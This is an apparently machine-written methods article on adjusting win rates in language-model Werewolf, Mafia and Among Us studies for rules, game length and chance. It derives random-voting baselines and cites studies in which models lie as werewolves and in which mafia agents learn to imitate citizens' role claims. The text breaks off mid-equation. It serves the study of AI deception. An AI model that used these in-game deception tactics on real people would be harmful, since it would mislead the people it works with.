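# Correcting win rates in language-model Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us for role advantage, game length and chance

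## Hidden-role games and what a win rate counts

Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is a party game in which a small team whose members know who is on each side hides within a larger team whose members don't. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised it in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. In recent years researchers have had language models play it in place of people. The rules force some players to lie and others to work out who is lying, and they determine the winner without a human judge. Most of these experiments report a win rate, which can reflect role advantage, game length and chance as well as skill at deceiving or detecting deception.

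### How a game runs

A moderator, which in these experiments is a program, secretly assigns each player a role. The werewolves (or mafia) form the hidden side, a small team whose members know each other and conceal their role. Everyone else belongs to the majority side, the villagers or town, and knows only their own role. Night and day then alternate. Each night, the hidden side chooses one majority-side player to eliminate, which is called the night kill. In the morning, the moderator announces who died, and the survivors discuss whom they suspect and hold a day vote to eliminate one player. The moderator usually then reveals that player's side or exact role, so the survivors can reconsider who accused or defended that player. The majority side wins once it has voted out every member of the hidden side. Under the most common stopping rule, the parity rule, the hidden side wins as soon as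 it has as many surviving players as the majority side.

Two majority-side roles have powers at night. The seer, or detective, checks one player each night and learns that player's role or side. The doctor, or nurse, protects one player from the night kill. The seer has the best information in the village, but deciding when to reveal it is hard. An announcement can expose a werewolf, but it also makes the seer the next target, and the village may not believe it because werewolves can claim to be the seer too. In *Werewolf Arena*, an early tournament between Gemini and GPT models, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) found that after 23.1% of GPT-3.5's reveals as seer, the village exiled the seer instead of the werewolf.

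Their game seats eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four plain villagers. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) use the same roster. The first night kill leaves five majority-side players against two werewolves. If the day vote removes a majority-side player, four remain, the next night kill leaves three, and a second mistaken vote brings the game to parity at two against two. If exactly one of the first two votes removes a werewolf, the game reaches a deciding third vote with two majority-side players against one werewolf. So long as the doctor saves nobody and every vote eliminates somebody, the game is a best of three, in which the village needs two correct votes before it makes two mistakes.

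Rule variants change this arithmetic. Bailis et al. and Agarwal et al. require a majority to exile anyone, so if the vote splits, the village exiles nobody and the werewolves still take their turn. Doerschuk-Tiberi et al. require only a plurality, but a tie eliminates nobody. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), seven players elect a sheriff whose vote counts as 1.5 votes, and a tie leads to a second ballot. Migdał (2013), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, breaks ties at random, so somebody leaves every day, and lets play continue until only one group is left.

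Stopping rules also vary, so two papers on "Werewolf" may well report win rates for rather different games. In Huang and Xiao's *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026), the mafia wins only when it strictly outnumbers the citizens, so the town gets one more vote if the two sides are equal in the morning. In the Chinese version that *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses, the wolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles.

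Among Us is a similar video game that replaces night and day with a shared map. Crewmates do tasks on the map while impostors look for chances to kill them, and the players discuss and vote only at meetings. The crewmates can win either by finishing every task or by ejecting every impostor. Both *Lies We Can See* (2026) and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keep this rule in their versions for language models.

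### Three figures with one name

Authors use "win rate" for three different quantities. A side's win rate is the share of all games that side won, such as the werewolves, whoever was playing them. A model's win rate is the share of its own games that its team won, whatever role the model held. A model's win rate in one role is the same share, counting only the games in which it held that role. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports a model's rate over all its games (Model Win Rate) and its rates on each of the two teams (Good Win Rate and Wolf Win Rate). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues split the rates further by role, dividing a model's wins as seer by its games as seer, and likewise for doctor, villager and werewolf.

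These figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model takes one seat in each of 100 games, 25 times as a werewolf and 75 times on the majority side. It wins 20 of its werewolf games and 30 of the others. Its win rate is 50% overall, 80% as a werewolf and 40% on the majority side. The werewolf side won 65 of the 100 games, which are the 20 that the model won as a werewolf and the 45 that it lost on the majority side. If the model had played equally many games on each side and won at the same rates, its overall win rate would have been 60%.

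The setting also limits which of the three makes sense. In self-play, one model fills every seat on both sides, so each decided game counts as both a win and a loss for that model, and only the side's win rate is informative. Comparing models requires cross-play, in which different models play each other.

### What goes into the figure

Each of these win rates depends on the rules, the model's own play, its teammates, its opponents, the roles it received, and luck. Most readers want to know only how well the model itself played.

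The rules can have a large effect on win rates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in all eight seats and ran 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of games, which the researchers attribute to a simple strategy in which the seer reveals its role at once and the doctor protects it every night. They then barred the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, changed tied votes to eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. Because the model stayed the same, the drop of almost 17 points comes from the rules and how that model plays under them.

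A model's win rate also depends on its opponents and teammates. Huang and Xiao ran most of their games with Claude Haiku 4.5 on both sides, but in one series of 30 games the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia. The town's win rate dropped by 22 percentage points even though Haiku still played the town, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2 to 42 points). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated how a team's average result changes when one model replaces another. Adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced, while GPT-5 mini was generally a weak teammate. An average model that is often teamed with Gemini 3 Pro Preview will therefore look better than it is.

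In an eight-player game, the team's result is weak evidence about any one player. A villager casts one of seven votes on the first day, and the games of Agarwal and colleagues averaged only 2.6 rounds of voting. If the werewolves choose their first victim at random and the doctor does not intervene, each majority-side player has a one-in-six chance of dying before speaking, yet still receives the team's win or loss. Individual votes also do little to distinguish the players. In *Game Arena*, every model scored close to the maximum for voting success, which the paper attributes to players agreeing on a target during the discussion and then voting with the group.

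One remedy is to play many more games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked eight models using 31,472 games, and the head-to-head results from the full set gave a consistent order. Samples of only 1,000 games contained on average about two cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) instead has one model fill every seat on a team. This removes the problem of mixed teammates, but the results then measure how well a model cooperates with copies of itself.

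### Elo ratings, log-odds and confidence intervals

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a record of wins and losses between pairs of players into one number per player. Only the gap between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, a player who is $d$ points ahead has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, which is 50% for no gap, 64% for 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Researchers often fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests based on the same idea.

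A team game has no natural pairs of opponents, so He and colleagues count every pairing of players across the two teams. They also fit separate ratings for each side. In Resistance, a game about hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini rated 1296 on the majority side, the best of ten models, but 1076 as a saboteur, near the middle of the ranking. A single rating would have hidden this difference. Elo does not by itself correct for a side's advantage, so a model's rating rises if it plays the favoured side more often.

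Log-odds are another way to write a probability $p$. They are the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.20, and 10% has −2.20. Log-odds are useful because the same shift can apply to different starting points without ever passing 0% or 100%. For example, adding 0.5 takes 25% to about 35%, and 50% to about 62%. Huang and Xiao score day votes with a measure called tilt, which is the shift in log-odds between how often a group eliminates hidden players and how often a blind vote would. Elo is the same scale in other units, with 100 points equal to about 0.58 in log-odds.

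A confidence interval gives a range of true values compatible with a measured figure. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value about 95% of the time over many repetitions of an experiment. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ games, a common approximation is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Seventy wins in 100 games gives 61% to 79%. The approximation is poor for seven wins in ten games, where Wilson's formula is better and gives roughly 40% to 89%. Where no simple formula exists, researchers use a bootstrap. They draw games at random from their record, with repeats, recalculate the figure a thousand times or more, and keep the middle 95% of the results. Huang and Xiao resample whole games because votes within one game depend on each other.

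Small samples can make a lopsided game look fair. Bailis and colleagues describe their set-up as relatively balanced because five of six models had self-play win rates between 40% and 60%. Each model played five such games, so those rates mean two or three wins. A side with a true win rate of 70% would win two or three of five games about 44% of the time. Playing more games fixes this problem but doesn't remove any advantage the rules give one side. The two villager win rates in *Game Arena*, 73.4% and 56.7%, each have an interval of about four points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between them.

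### The inference under test

Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games, of which the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended with no declared winner. The werewolves therefore won 87.5% of the decided games. We need to test whether the werewolves' 70% win rate shows that the models deceive better than they detect. The paper's guiding hypothesis is that "deception scales more quickly than detection". Agarwal and colleagues base their verdict mostly on labels that the players attached to individual statements, not on the win rate. But they do connect the two, and explain the werewolves' success by the villagers' failure to turn suspicion into reliable discrimination.

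The same reasoning gives odd results elsewhere. With the same roster of eight and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in every seat, the werewolves won 26.6% of games under the standard rules and 43.3% under the revised ones, which introduced peaceful ties, a rotating speaking order and new restrictions on the doctor. This would imply that the model is better at detecting than deceiving, and that the rule changes improved its ability to deceive.

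Four factors can move a win rate to 70%, or to 27%, with no difference in skill between deceiving and detecting. Team sizes and rules determine how many mistakes the majority side can make and still win, and two sides that eliminate players at random generally do not win half the games each. Game length matters because a slight edge in each day vote adds up over many votes, so the same ability yields a different win rate in a long game than in a short one. Elimination order matters because a village that loses its seer on the first night faces a harder task than one that loses a plain villager, and the werewolves may have picked the seer by luck. Role mix, the shares of a model's games that it played in each role, cannot affect a side's win rate in self-play. In cross-play, it can raise the win rate of a model that drew the favoured side more often, or of a side whose seats went more often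 to the stronger models.

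## Calculating the win rate under random voting

If every day vote eliminated a living player at random, skill at lying or spotting lies could not affect who won. The hidden side would still win a predictable share of games, which is the chance baseline. This baseline depends on the number of players, the number of wolves and the rules. For a game without special roles, calculating it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

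### The recurrence

Migdał writes $w(n,m)$ for the probability that the hidden side wins when $n$ players are alive, $m$ of them are wolves, and a day vote comes next. A random vote hits a villager with probability $(n-m)/n$ and a wolf with probability $m/n$. Either way, the wolves then kill a villager at night, so a full round removes two players. The hidden side's chance is the average of its chances in the two positions that can follow, weighted by how likely each one is:

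$$w(n,m)=\frac{m}{n}\,w(n-2,m-1)+\frac{n-m}{n}\,w(n-2,m)$$

The calculation has two boundary conditions. The village wins when no wolves remain, so $w(n,0)=0$. In Migdał's version, the wolves win once they outnumber the villagers, so $w(n,m)=1$ whenever $m>n-m$. Without special roles all villagers are alike, so it doesn't matter which one the wolves kill.

Take eight players, two of them wolves, and start from the smallest positions. One wolf against one villager is a coin toss, because a tied vote eliminates one of them at random. The larger positions follow from it:

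- $w(2,1)=\frac12$
- $w(4,1)=\frac34\cdot\frac12=\frac38$ and $w(4,2)=\frac12\cdot1+\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac34$
- $w(6,1)=\frac56\cdot\frac38=\frac5{16}$ and $w(6,2)=\frac23\cdot\frac34+\frac13\cdot\frac38=\frac58$
- $w(8,2)=\frac34\cdot\frac58+\frac14\cdot\frac5{16}=\frac{35}{64}$

The wolves win 54.7% of these games, which is close to even. Under the more common parity rule, the wolves already win at one against one and two against two, so $w(2,1)=w(4,2)=1$. The same steps then give $w(4,1)=\frac34$, $w(6,1)=\frac58$, $w(6,2)=\frac{11}{12}$ and $w(8,2)=\frac{27}{32}$, or 84.4%. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026), a study of the television game The Traitors, lists the same value.

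Many games also open with a night kill, so the first vote has seven players. The recurrence then gives $w(3,1)=\frac23$, $w(5,1)=\frac8{15}$, $w(5,2)=\frac{13}{15}$ and $w(7,2)=\frac{27}{35}$ (77.1%). The two stopping rules give the same answer here because an odd number of voters can't split evenly between wolves and villagers.

| Rules for eight players, two of them wolves | Players alive at each vote | Wolves' chance of winning |
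|---|---|---|
| Day first, wolves must outnumber villagers | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 35/64 = 54.7% |
| Day first, parity rule | 8, 6, 4 | 27/32 = 84.4% |
| Night kill first, either stopping rule | 7, 5, 3 | 27/35 = 77.1% |

In all three games, the village must vote out two wolves to win. Requiring the wolves to outnumber the villagers to win gives the village a fourth vote in which to do this. With the same eight players and no deception, that extra vote lowers the wolves' win rate from 84% to 55%.

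Listing the ways the village can win confirms the night-first figure. The village eliminates wolves in the first and second votes with probability $\frac27\cdot\frac15=\frac6{105}$, in the first and third with $\frac27\cdot\frac45\cdot\frac13=\frac8{105}$, and in the second and third with $\frac57\cdot\frac25\cdot\frac13=\frac{10}{105}$. These add up to $\frac{24}{105}$, or 22.9%, so the wolves win 77.1% of the time.

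For larger games it's easier to write a short program, and published values can test it. Huang and Xiao give $w(16,3)=0.576$ and $w(100,7)=0.530$ for the rule that wolves must outnumber villagers. A program that returns 0.829 for 16 players and three wolves has applied the parity rule instead. Migdał's closed form gives another check:

$$w(n,m)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{m}{i}(-1)^i\frac{(n-i)!!}{n!!\,\big((n \bmod 2)-i\big)!!}$$

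The double factorial $n!!$ is the product of every second positive integer from $n$ down, so $7!!=7\cdot5\cdot3\cdot1$. By convention $0!!=(-1)!!=1$ and $(-3)!!=-1$, and any term with a negative even double factorial in the denominator is zero. For seven players and two wolves the formula gives $2\cdot\frac{48}{105}-\frac{15}{105}=\frac{27}{35}$, as before.

### Why one more villager can help the wolves

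Adding a villager often lowers the village's chance of winning. In Migdał's version of the game, a single wolf wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% with nine, despite the five extra villagers.

A lone wolf wins if it survives every vote. In a four-player game, votes take place with four and two players left, so the wolf's chance of winning is $\frac34\cdot\frac12=\frac38$. In a nine-player game, votes take place with nine, seven, five and three players left, so its chance is $\frac89\cdot\frac67\cdot\frac45\cdot\frac23=\frac{128}{315}$. The wolf does slightly better in the larger game despite facing more votes, because a random final vote among three players finds it only a third of the time, compared with half the time when two players are left.

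*Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) explains the pattern by the number of rounds. Each round removes two players, so one extra villager often makes every vote less likely to eliminate a wolf without adding another vote. Adding two villagers always adds a vote, and Migdał proves that doing so always lowers the wolves' chance of winning.

Whether wolves do better with an odd or even number of players at the first vote depends on the stopping rule. An odd number favours them when they must outnumber the villagers. Under the parity rule an even number does, which is why an opening night kill lowers their win rate by seven points in the table. The village then votes with 7, 5 and 3 players left instead of 8, 6 and 4, so it has the same number of votes but a better chance of eliminating a wolf in each. Likewise, adding a villager to a night-first game with eight players and two wolves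 makes it harder for the village, raising the wolves' baseline win rate from 77.1% to 84.4%.

The effect persists as the number of players grows. Migdał shows that, for a single wolf, the ratio between its chances of winning at neighbouring odd and even player counts approaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Interpolating between two table sizes is therefore an unsafe way to estimate a baseline.

### Why a fair game needs so few wolves

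The number of hidden players that gives each team an even chance of winning grows with the square root of the total number of players. Two wolves make up a quarter of an eight-player game, but a fair game with 100 players needs only six or seven wolves.

Villagers can die by day or by night, but wolves can die only by day, so the wolves' share of the group tends to grow. Migdał's approximation for the average number of wolves left after $t$ rounds is $M\sqrt{1-2t/N}$, where $N$ and $M$ are the starting numbers of players and wolves. When a quarter of the players remain, about half the wolves do, so their share has doubled. Starting from seven wolves among 100 players, about 3.5 wolves remain when there are 25 players left and 1.4 when there are four. Extended to one remaining player, the formula gives $M/\sqrt N$. The village usually wins when $M$ is much smaller than $\sqrt N$, and the wolves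 usually win when it is much larger, so the outcome is uncertain only when $M$ is comparable to $\sqrt N$.

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) sets the number of wolves at $\eta\sqrt R$, where $R$ is the number of players, and proves that for any fixed $\eta$ the wolves' chance of winning stays between two limits, both strictly between 0 and 1, however large the game becomes. Those limits approach 0 as $\eta$ shrinks and 1 as it grows. Part of the proof uses the quantity $M_t(M_t-1)/R_t$, where $M_t$ is the number of wolves and $R_t$ the number of players alive after round $t$. Its expected value does not change from one round to the next, which restricts how often a small group of wolves can become a large share of the surviving players.

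Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the theorem doesn't establish the square-root law. Yao's counterexample is a win probability of $M/(R+M)$, which is near one half only when the wolves are a fixed share of the players. It appears to meet the theorem's conditions only because Yao lets the limits change with $R$. The limits in the theorem depend on $\eta$ alone, and with $\eta\sqrt R$ wolves Yao's formula falls to zero as the game grows, so the theorem rules it out. Yao's replacement for the theorem includes an upper bound of roughly $m/\sqrt n$, which fails for odd numbers of players. With two villagers and one wolf, the wolf wins two thirds of the time, but the bound is about 0.58.

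Braverman and colleagues estimated by simulation that a fair team has $0.643\sqrt R$ wolves. Huang and Xiao calculated the size exactly for even numbers of players, under the rule that wolves must outnumber villagers to win. For games of 8 to 100 players, they found values between $0.646\sqrt n$ and $0.657\sqrt n$; a game of 16 would need 2.59 wolves. Because the number of wolves must be whole, small games can rarely be fair. With eight players, one wolf wins 27.3% of games and two win 54.7%.

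Huang and Xiao also derived what happens in very large games. If $x=m/\sqrt n$ stays fixed while the game grows, the wolves' chance approaches

$$2\Phi(x)-1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Setting this to one half gives $x=0.6745$, the fair ratio for a very large game. For 100 players and seven wolves, $x$ is 0.7 and the limit is 51.6%, close to the exact 53.0%. Adding a correction of $x^2\varphi(x)/\sqrt n$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, brings it to 53.1%. For 16 players and three wolves, the limit is 54.7% against an exact 57.6%.

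This limit applies to even numbers of players and to games in which wolves must outnumber villagers. Under the parity rule, three wolves among 16 players win 82.9% of the time, so the formula would be off by 28 percentage points. For the table sizes researchers use, the recurrence is just as quick to compute and avoids this error.

The square root arises because there is one day vote for every night kill. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if $d$ of every $r$ eliminations are day votes, the fair number of wolves grows as $R^{d/r}$. With two night kills per vote, it would grow as the cube root of $R$.

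### The case for voting at random

Random voting has been an assumption so far, but Braverman and colleagues argue that it's the best either side can do when nobody's behaviour reveals anything about their role. Their argument is for a game without detectives in which players care only about whether their team wins, not whether they survive.

The village can force a random elimination. Each of the $R$ living players is assigned a number from 0 to $R-1$, and everyone announces a number in that range at the same moment. The players add the announced numbers, divide the sum by $R$, and vote for the player whose number is the remainder. If seven players announce numbers that add up to 31, the remainder is 3, so everybody votes for player 3. As long as one villager picks at random, the remainder is random whatever the wolves pick. The wolves also can't outvote the villagers while the villagers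 are a majority, so the wolves can do no better than $w(n,m)$.

The wolves can also force a random elimination by copying the villagers. Whatever plan the village adopts, each wolf can follow it exactly as a villager would. The village then cannot tell wolves from villagers, so its vote hits a wolf only as often as a random vote would. The village therefore can do no better than $w(n,m)$. Since each side can hold the other to $w(n,m)$, it is the value of the game.

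Migdał argues more briefly that a wolf can always act like a villager, because it knows everything a villager knows and more. He adds that this works only in a game with "no psychological part", where nobody turns red when accused. Irpan (2015), in *perfectly intelligent mafia*, sets the same condition, that the wolves leak no information.

The argument has a small gap when the two sides are equal in number, because the villagers lack the majority needed to enforce the random draw. Migdał assumes a random elimination there. Wang shows that the wolves can do better if the draw picks one of them, by all voting for a single villager. This ties the vote and gives them another coin toss. With two wolves against two villagers, it raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. Applying the recurrence with this change raises their win rate in the eight-player game from 54.7% to 60.9%. Under the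 parity rule, the wolves win as soon as the sides are equal, so this vote never takes place.

### Where the argument fails once players talk

In most language-model games the players speak in turn, so they cannot announce their numbers simultaneously. The last speaker, who may be a wolf, could then choose a number that makes the total select a particular victim.

Players who can't make a joint draw might each vote at random instead, but this helps the wolves more than eliminating a random player does. Knight calculated what happens when every villager votes for a random other player and the wolves all vote for the same villager. Compared with random elimination, the wolves' chance of winning rises from 77.1% to 89.6% with seven players at the first vote, and from 84.4% to 92.0% with eight. With four wolves among 22 players, it rises from 86.4% to 99.9%. The villagers can't object, because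 a wolf's vote looks the same as a random one.

Knight's remedy is for every player to vote for the next person in an agreed order. Everyone then receives one vote and a random tie-break decides, so the elimination is random and any wolf who votes differently gives itself away. The village votes that player out the next day. With two wolves alive and six or fewer players left, the wolves can break the agreement and win before the village can punish them, so from then on Knight has the villagers vote at random. In a game that starts with seven players, two of them wolves, the agreement covers the first vote, and the second as well if the first removed a wolf. This lowers the wolves' chance of winning from 89.6% to 83.3%.

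Voting rules can make random ballots even less like a random elimination. In the game of Bailis and colleagues, an exile needs a majority. If seven players each vote for a random other player, someone gets the necessary four votes only about 6% of the time. The village would eliminate nobody on most days, and the wolves would win almost every game. The chance baseline instead assumes that every vote eliminates someone and that each living player is equally likely to be eliminated.

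More importantly, language models do leak information about their roles. Huang and Xiao studied the first games played by Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which had no notes from earlier games. When all players wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, 91% of citizens' statements declared "I am a citizen", but only 30% of the mafia's did. Staying silent about one's role was therefore a clue, and the first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with the 4.3 expected by chance. When the agents spoke in turn, mafia members who had heard the claim began to copy it, and the first vote hit a mafia member in only 1 of 23 games. With only 23 games, we can't be sure this was worse than chance.

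The leak faded as each agent rewrote its strategy notes after every game. Within three games, most citizens had stopped declaring their role. The first vote's accuracy then fell from 3 times chance to 1.7 times, and later to 1.2 times. The same model under the same rules can play close to randomly or far from it, depending on how the players speak and what they have learned. Tilt measures the distance from random play for each vote.

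Players can also respond to each other without moving far from chance. In *Cumulative suspicion and absorption dynamics in an agent-based Mafia game*, Stock and da Silva (2026) simulated a game in which suspicion of each player builds up over time and the most suspected players are the most likely to be eliminated. They compared the results with random elimination, under which the chance of having removed all $N_m$ mafia members by time $\tau$ is at first about $(\tau/N)^{N_m}$. The simulations matched this prediction increasingly well as the mafia's share of the players shrank. Accusations that build on earlier suspicion therefore don't prove that a group is identifying its werewolves.

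### Adding a seer and a doctor

The recurrence fails when there are special roles, because the outcome then also depends on who dies and what the survivors know. Braverman and colleagues showed that a single detective gives the village a real chance even against wolves who make up a fixed share of a very large group. Without a detective, the village would almost certainly lose. In their winning strategy, the detective secretly tells confirmed villagers about each other, so that they can vote as a bloc after the detective dies. Identifying villagers therefore matters more than identifying wolves. But the strategy needs private messages and secret ballots, which most language-model games don't offer, so the result doesn't give a baseline for those games.

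The practical alternative is to simulate games in which every player makes random legal moves. This requires a policy for each role, meaning a fixed rule for how the player uses its power and how the others use the resulting information. The choice of policies greatly affects the win rate. One example is the eight-player game with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. This example assumes that a night kill comes first, the parity rule applies, and every vote eliminates somebody.

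In the simplest policy, players ignore everything the others say. The seer checks random players, which has no effect, and the doctor protects a random living player each night, possibly itself. The wolves then win 77.9% of games, slightly more than the 77.1% they would win with no doctor. The odd-even effect explains why the doctor slightly hurts the village. One successful save leaves eight players at the first vote instead of seven, so the village gets the same number of votes but has worse odds of voting out a wolf in each. The village gains another vote only with a second save.

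Now suppose that the seer announces its result on the first morning and everyone believes it. The village votes out a wolf the seer has named. If the seer has cleared a villager instead, the village picks at random among the players who are still unconfirmed. The wolves kill the seer the next night and a surviving cleared villager after that, and the doctor saves nobody. There are three cases:

- The seer dies on the first night, with probability 1/6, and the wolves win 77.1% of the time.
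- The seer survives and finds a wolf, with probability 5/21, and the wolves win 53.3% of the time.
- The seer survives and clears a villager, with probability 25/42, and the wolves win 71.1% of the time.

Weighting these gives the wolves 67.9%. Waiting can help the village more, because the seer collects more results before becoming a target. Wang simulated games in which nobody may falsely claim to be the seer, to find the best round to reveal everything. For five villagers, a seer and two wolves, the second round was best, and the village won 47% of the time.

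| What the special roles do | Wolves' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Village ignores the seer, doctor saves nobody | 77.1% |
| Village ignores the seer, doctor protects at random | 77.9% |
| Village believes the seer on the first morning, doctor saves nobody | 67.9% |
| Village believes the seer in the second round, no doctor (Wang) | about 53% |

A werewolf win rate of 65% would be below three of these baselines and above the other. None is the only correct one, but real games can show which assumptions are reasonable. In Huang and Xiao's games with a detective, after the detective announced itself, the mafia killed it the following night in 40 of 46 cases, and no mafia member pretended to be the detective in 120 games. This supports assuming that the wolves target the seer after it speaks and never impersonate it. Bailis and colleagues saw models impersonate the seer in other games, where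 a baseline that assumes everyone believes the true seer would overstate the village's chance of winning.

### The simulation in steps

A program for these baselines needs only the rules and the policies, with no language model involved.

1. Write down the rules: the roster, whether night comes first, when the wolves win, and any limits on whom the doctor may protect.
2. Deal the roles at random.
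3. Play the night. The wolves pick a random living player from the majority side, the doctor picks a legal target, and the seer checks someone it has not checked before. Remove the victim unless the doctor chose the same player. Decide in advance whether a seer who dies that night can still pass on its result.
4. Check whether either side has won.
5. Play the day. If the policy says that the village acts on the seer's information, apply it. Otherwise remove one living player, drawn at random. Don't simulate separate random ballots, which would bring back the problems with vote-splitting and collusion.
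6. Check again whether either side has won, and if not, return to step 3.
7. Repeat for 100,000 games and report the share that the wolves won. At that number, sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

The simulation can first be checked by running it without the special roles and comparing its output with the exact win rates for the eight-player game: 0.771 with night first, 0.844 with day first, and 0.547 with day first when wolves must outnumber villagers. Knight did a larger check of this kind, simulating 500,000 games for each of several hundred combinations of players, wolves and voting strategies. Every simulated win rate was within 0.002 of the exact one.

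The next step is to change one policy at a time and report each result with the assumption behind it. If the observed win rate lies outside the range of these results, the choice of policy doesn't change whether it is above or below chance. If it lies inside, the comparison depends on what the seer, the doctor and their listeners do, and the game transcripts must be checked to see which policy is closest to actual play.

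## Choosing a reference: random play, self-play, silence or people

The choice of reference can change which side appears to have the advantage. In an eight-player game with two wolves and a night kill first, the wolves win 77.1% of the time if players vote at random. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats under standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gemini's game had a seer and a doctor, while the random-voting game had no special roles.

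Researchers compare win rates with four kinds of reference: random voting, self-play, games without discussion, and games between people. Each answers a different question.

### Random voting

The chance baseline needs no language model, so it stays the same as models improve. But in a game with special roles, it depends on the policies chosen for those roles, and that choice can reverse the result.

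The seer-doctor strategy in Gemini's games is a good example. The seer learns another player's role each night, and the wolves can't kill the seer as long as the doctor lives and protects it every night.

To see how much this strategy achieves by itself, we can add it to a village that otherwise votes at random. Suppose that the doctor saves nobody on the first night, that the seer announces its results every morning, and that everyone believes it. The village votes out any wolf the seer has named, and otherwise picks at random among the players the seer has not cleared. While the doctor lives, the wolves kill a random majority-side player other than the seer. Once the doctor is dead, they kill the seer and then any cleared players. The result depends on the first night:

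- The wolves kill the seer, with probability 1/6, and win 77.1% of the time.
- The wolves kill the doctor, with probability 1/6, and win 66.0% of the time.
- The wolves kill a plain villager, with probability 4/6, and win 25.9% of the time.

Together these give the wolves a 41% win rate, compared with 68% when the seer speaks on the first morning and the doctor never saves anyone. The villagers win the other 59% of games, even though nobody detects a lie. Most of the gap between the two headline figures therefore comes from how the village uses its special roles. Gemini's villagers won 73.4% of games, and the remaining 14 points could come from better voting, but also from details such as a doctor who protects itself on the first night.

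Random voting is also different from playing against a random opponent. He et al. built a scripted player that chooses among its legal moves at random, and in the hidden-role games it played the side opposite each model. A model's results against this player show how well it exploits an opponent with no strategy, not how a game between two random players would end. They also warn that the scripted player's strength depends on how it samples its moves. Theirs picks a type of action first and then a variant, so having many variants doesn't make a type more likely to be chosen.

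### Testing rules by self-play

Researchers use self-play to balance a game because nobody can calculate perfect play for a game played in ordinary language. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested the standard rules, the final rules and two intermediate rule sets with 500 games each.

| Rule set | Who speaks and votes first | Tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player twice in a row | Villagers' win rate |
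|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Eliminates a tied player at random | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
| No self-protection | Random | Eliminates a tied player at random | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Fixed | Eliminates nobody | No | Yes | 60.6% |
| Balanced | Rotates | Eliminates nobody | No | No | 56.7% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. Stopping the doctor from protecting itself made no measurable difference. The 11.8-point drop from the second rule set to the third is clear, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18 points. The last drop, of 3.9 points, could be chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2.

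Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present the new rules as a way to break up the partnership between seer and doctor. However, the villagers had already lost most of their advantage under the third rule set, when the doctor could still protect the seer every night. The ban on protecting the same player twice in a row was added only in the last step, so the tests don't show that this ban is what weakened the villagers.

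The new rule for ties may explain more. When a day vote eliminates nobody, the village loses a chance to remove a wolf, while the wolves still make their night kill. In the game without special roles, a tie on the first day would leave six players at the next vote instead of the usual five, and would raise the wolves' chance of winning under random voting from 77.1% to 91.7%. But the third rule set also fixed the order of speaking and voting, so the tests can't separate the effects of the two changes. That would require a test that changes only the tie rule.

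Under the final rules, the villagers still have a small advantage with this model, winning 56.7% of games, with an interval of about 52% to 61%. The balance could be different for another model, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that win rates vary with the model and the strategies it uses. They regard self-play as a reliable way to compare rule sets, which is a more modest claim than saying that a rule set is fair.

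These tests used 500 games per rule set, which makes them far more precise than the earlier balance check by Bailis and colleagues, which had five self-play games per model. But these tests used a single model, while Bailis and colleagues tried six.

### Why self-play mixes the game with the model

The results of He and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters. Their version of Werewolf has six players, including two werewolves, a seer and a witch, who can heal one player and poison another during the game. It uses the parity rule. Each of ten models filled every seat for 30 or 60 games, with these results:

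| Model in every seat | Werewolves' win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% |
| Gemma3-4B | 77% |
| Gemma3-12B | 90% |

Although the rules were identical, a researcher who tested the game with GPT-5-mini would conclude that it favours the villagers, while one who used Gemma3-12B would conclude that it heavily favours the werewolves.

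A simple model shows why. Let $b$ stand for the advantage that the rules give the werewolves, $h_A$ for model A's strength as werewolves, and $v_B$ for model B's strength as villagers, all in log-odds. When A plays the werewolves against B, the log-odds of a werewolf win are

$$b+h_A-v_B$$

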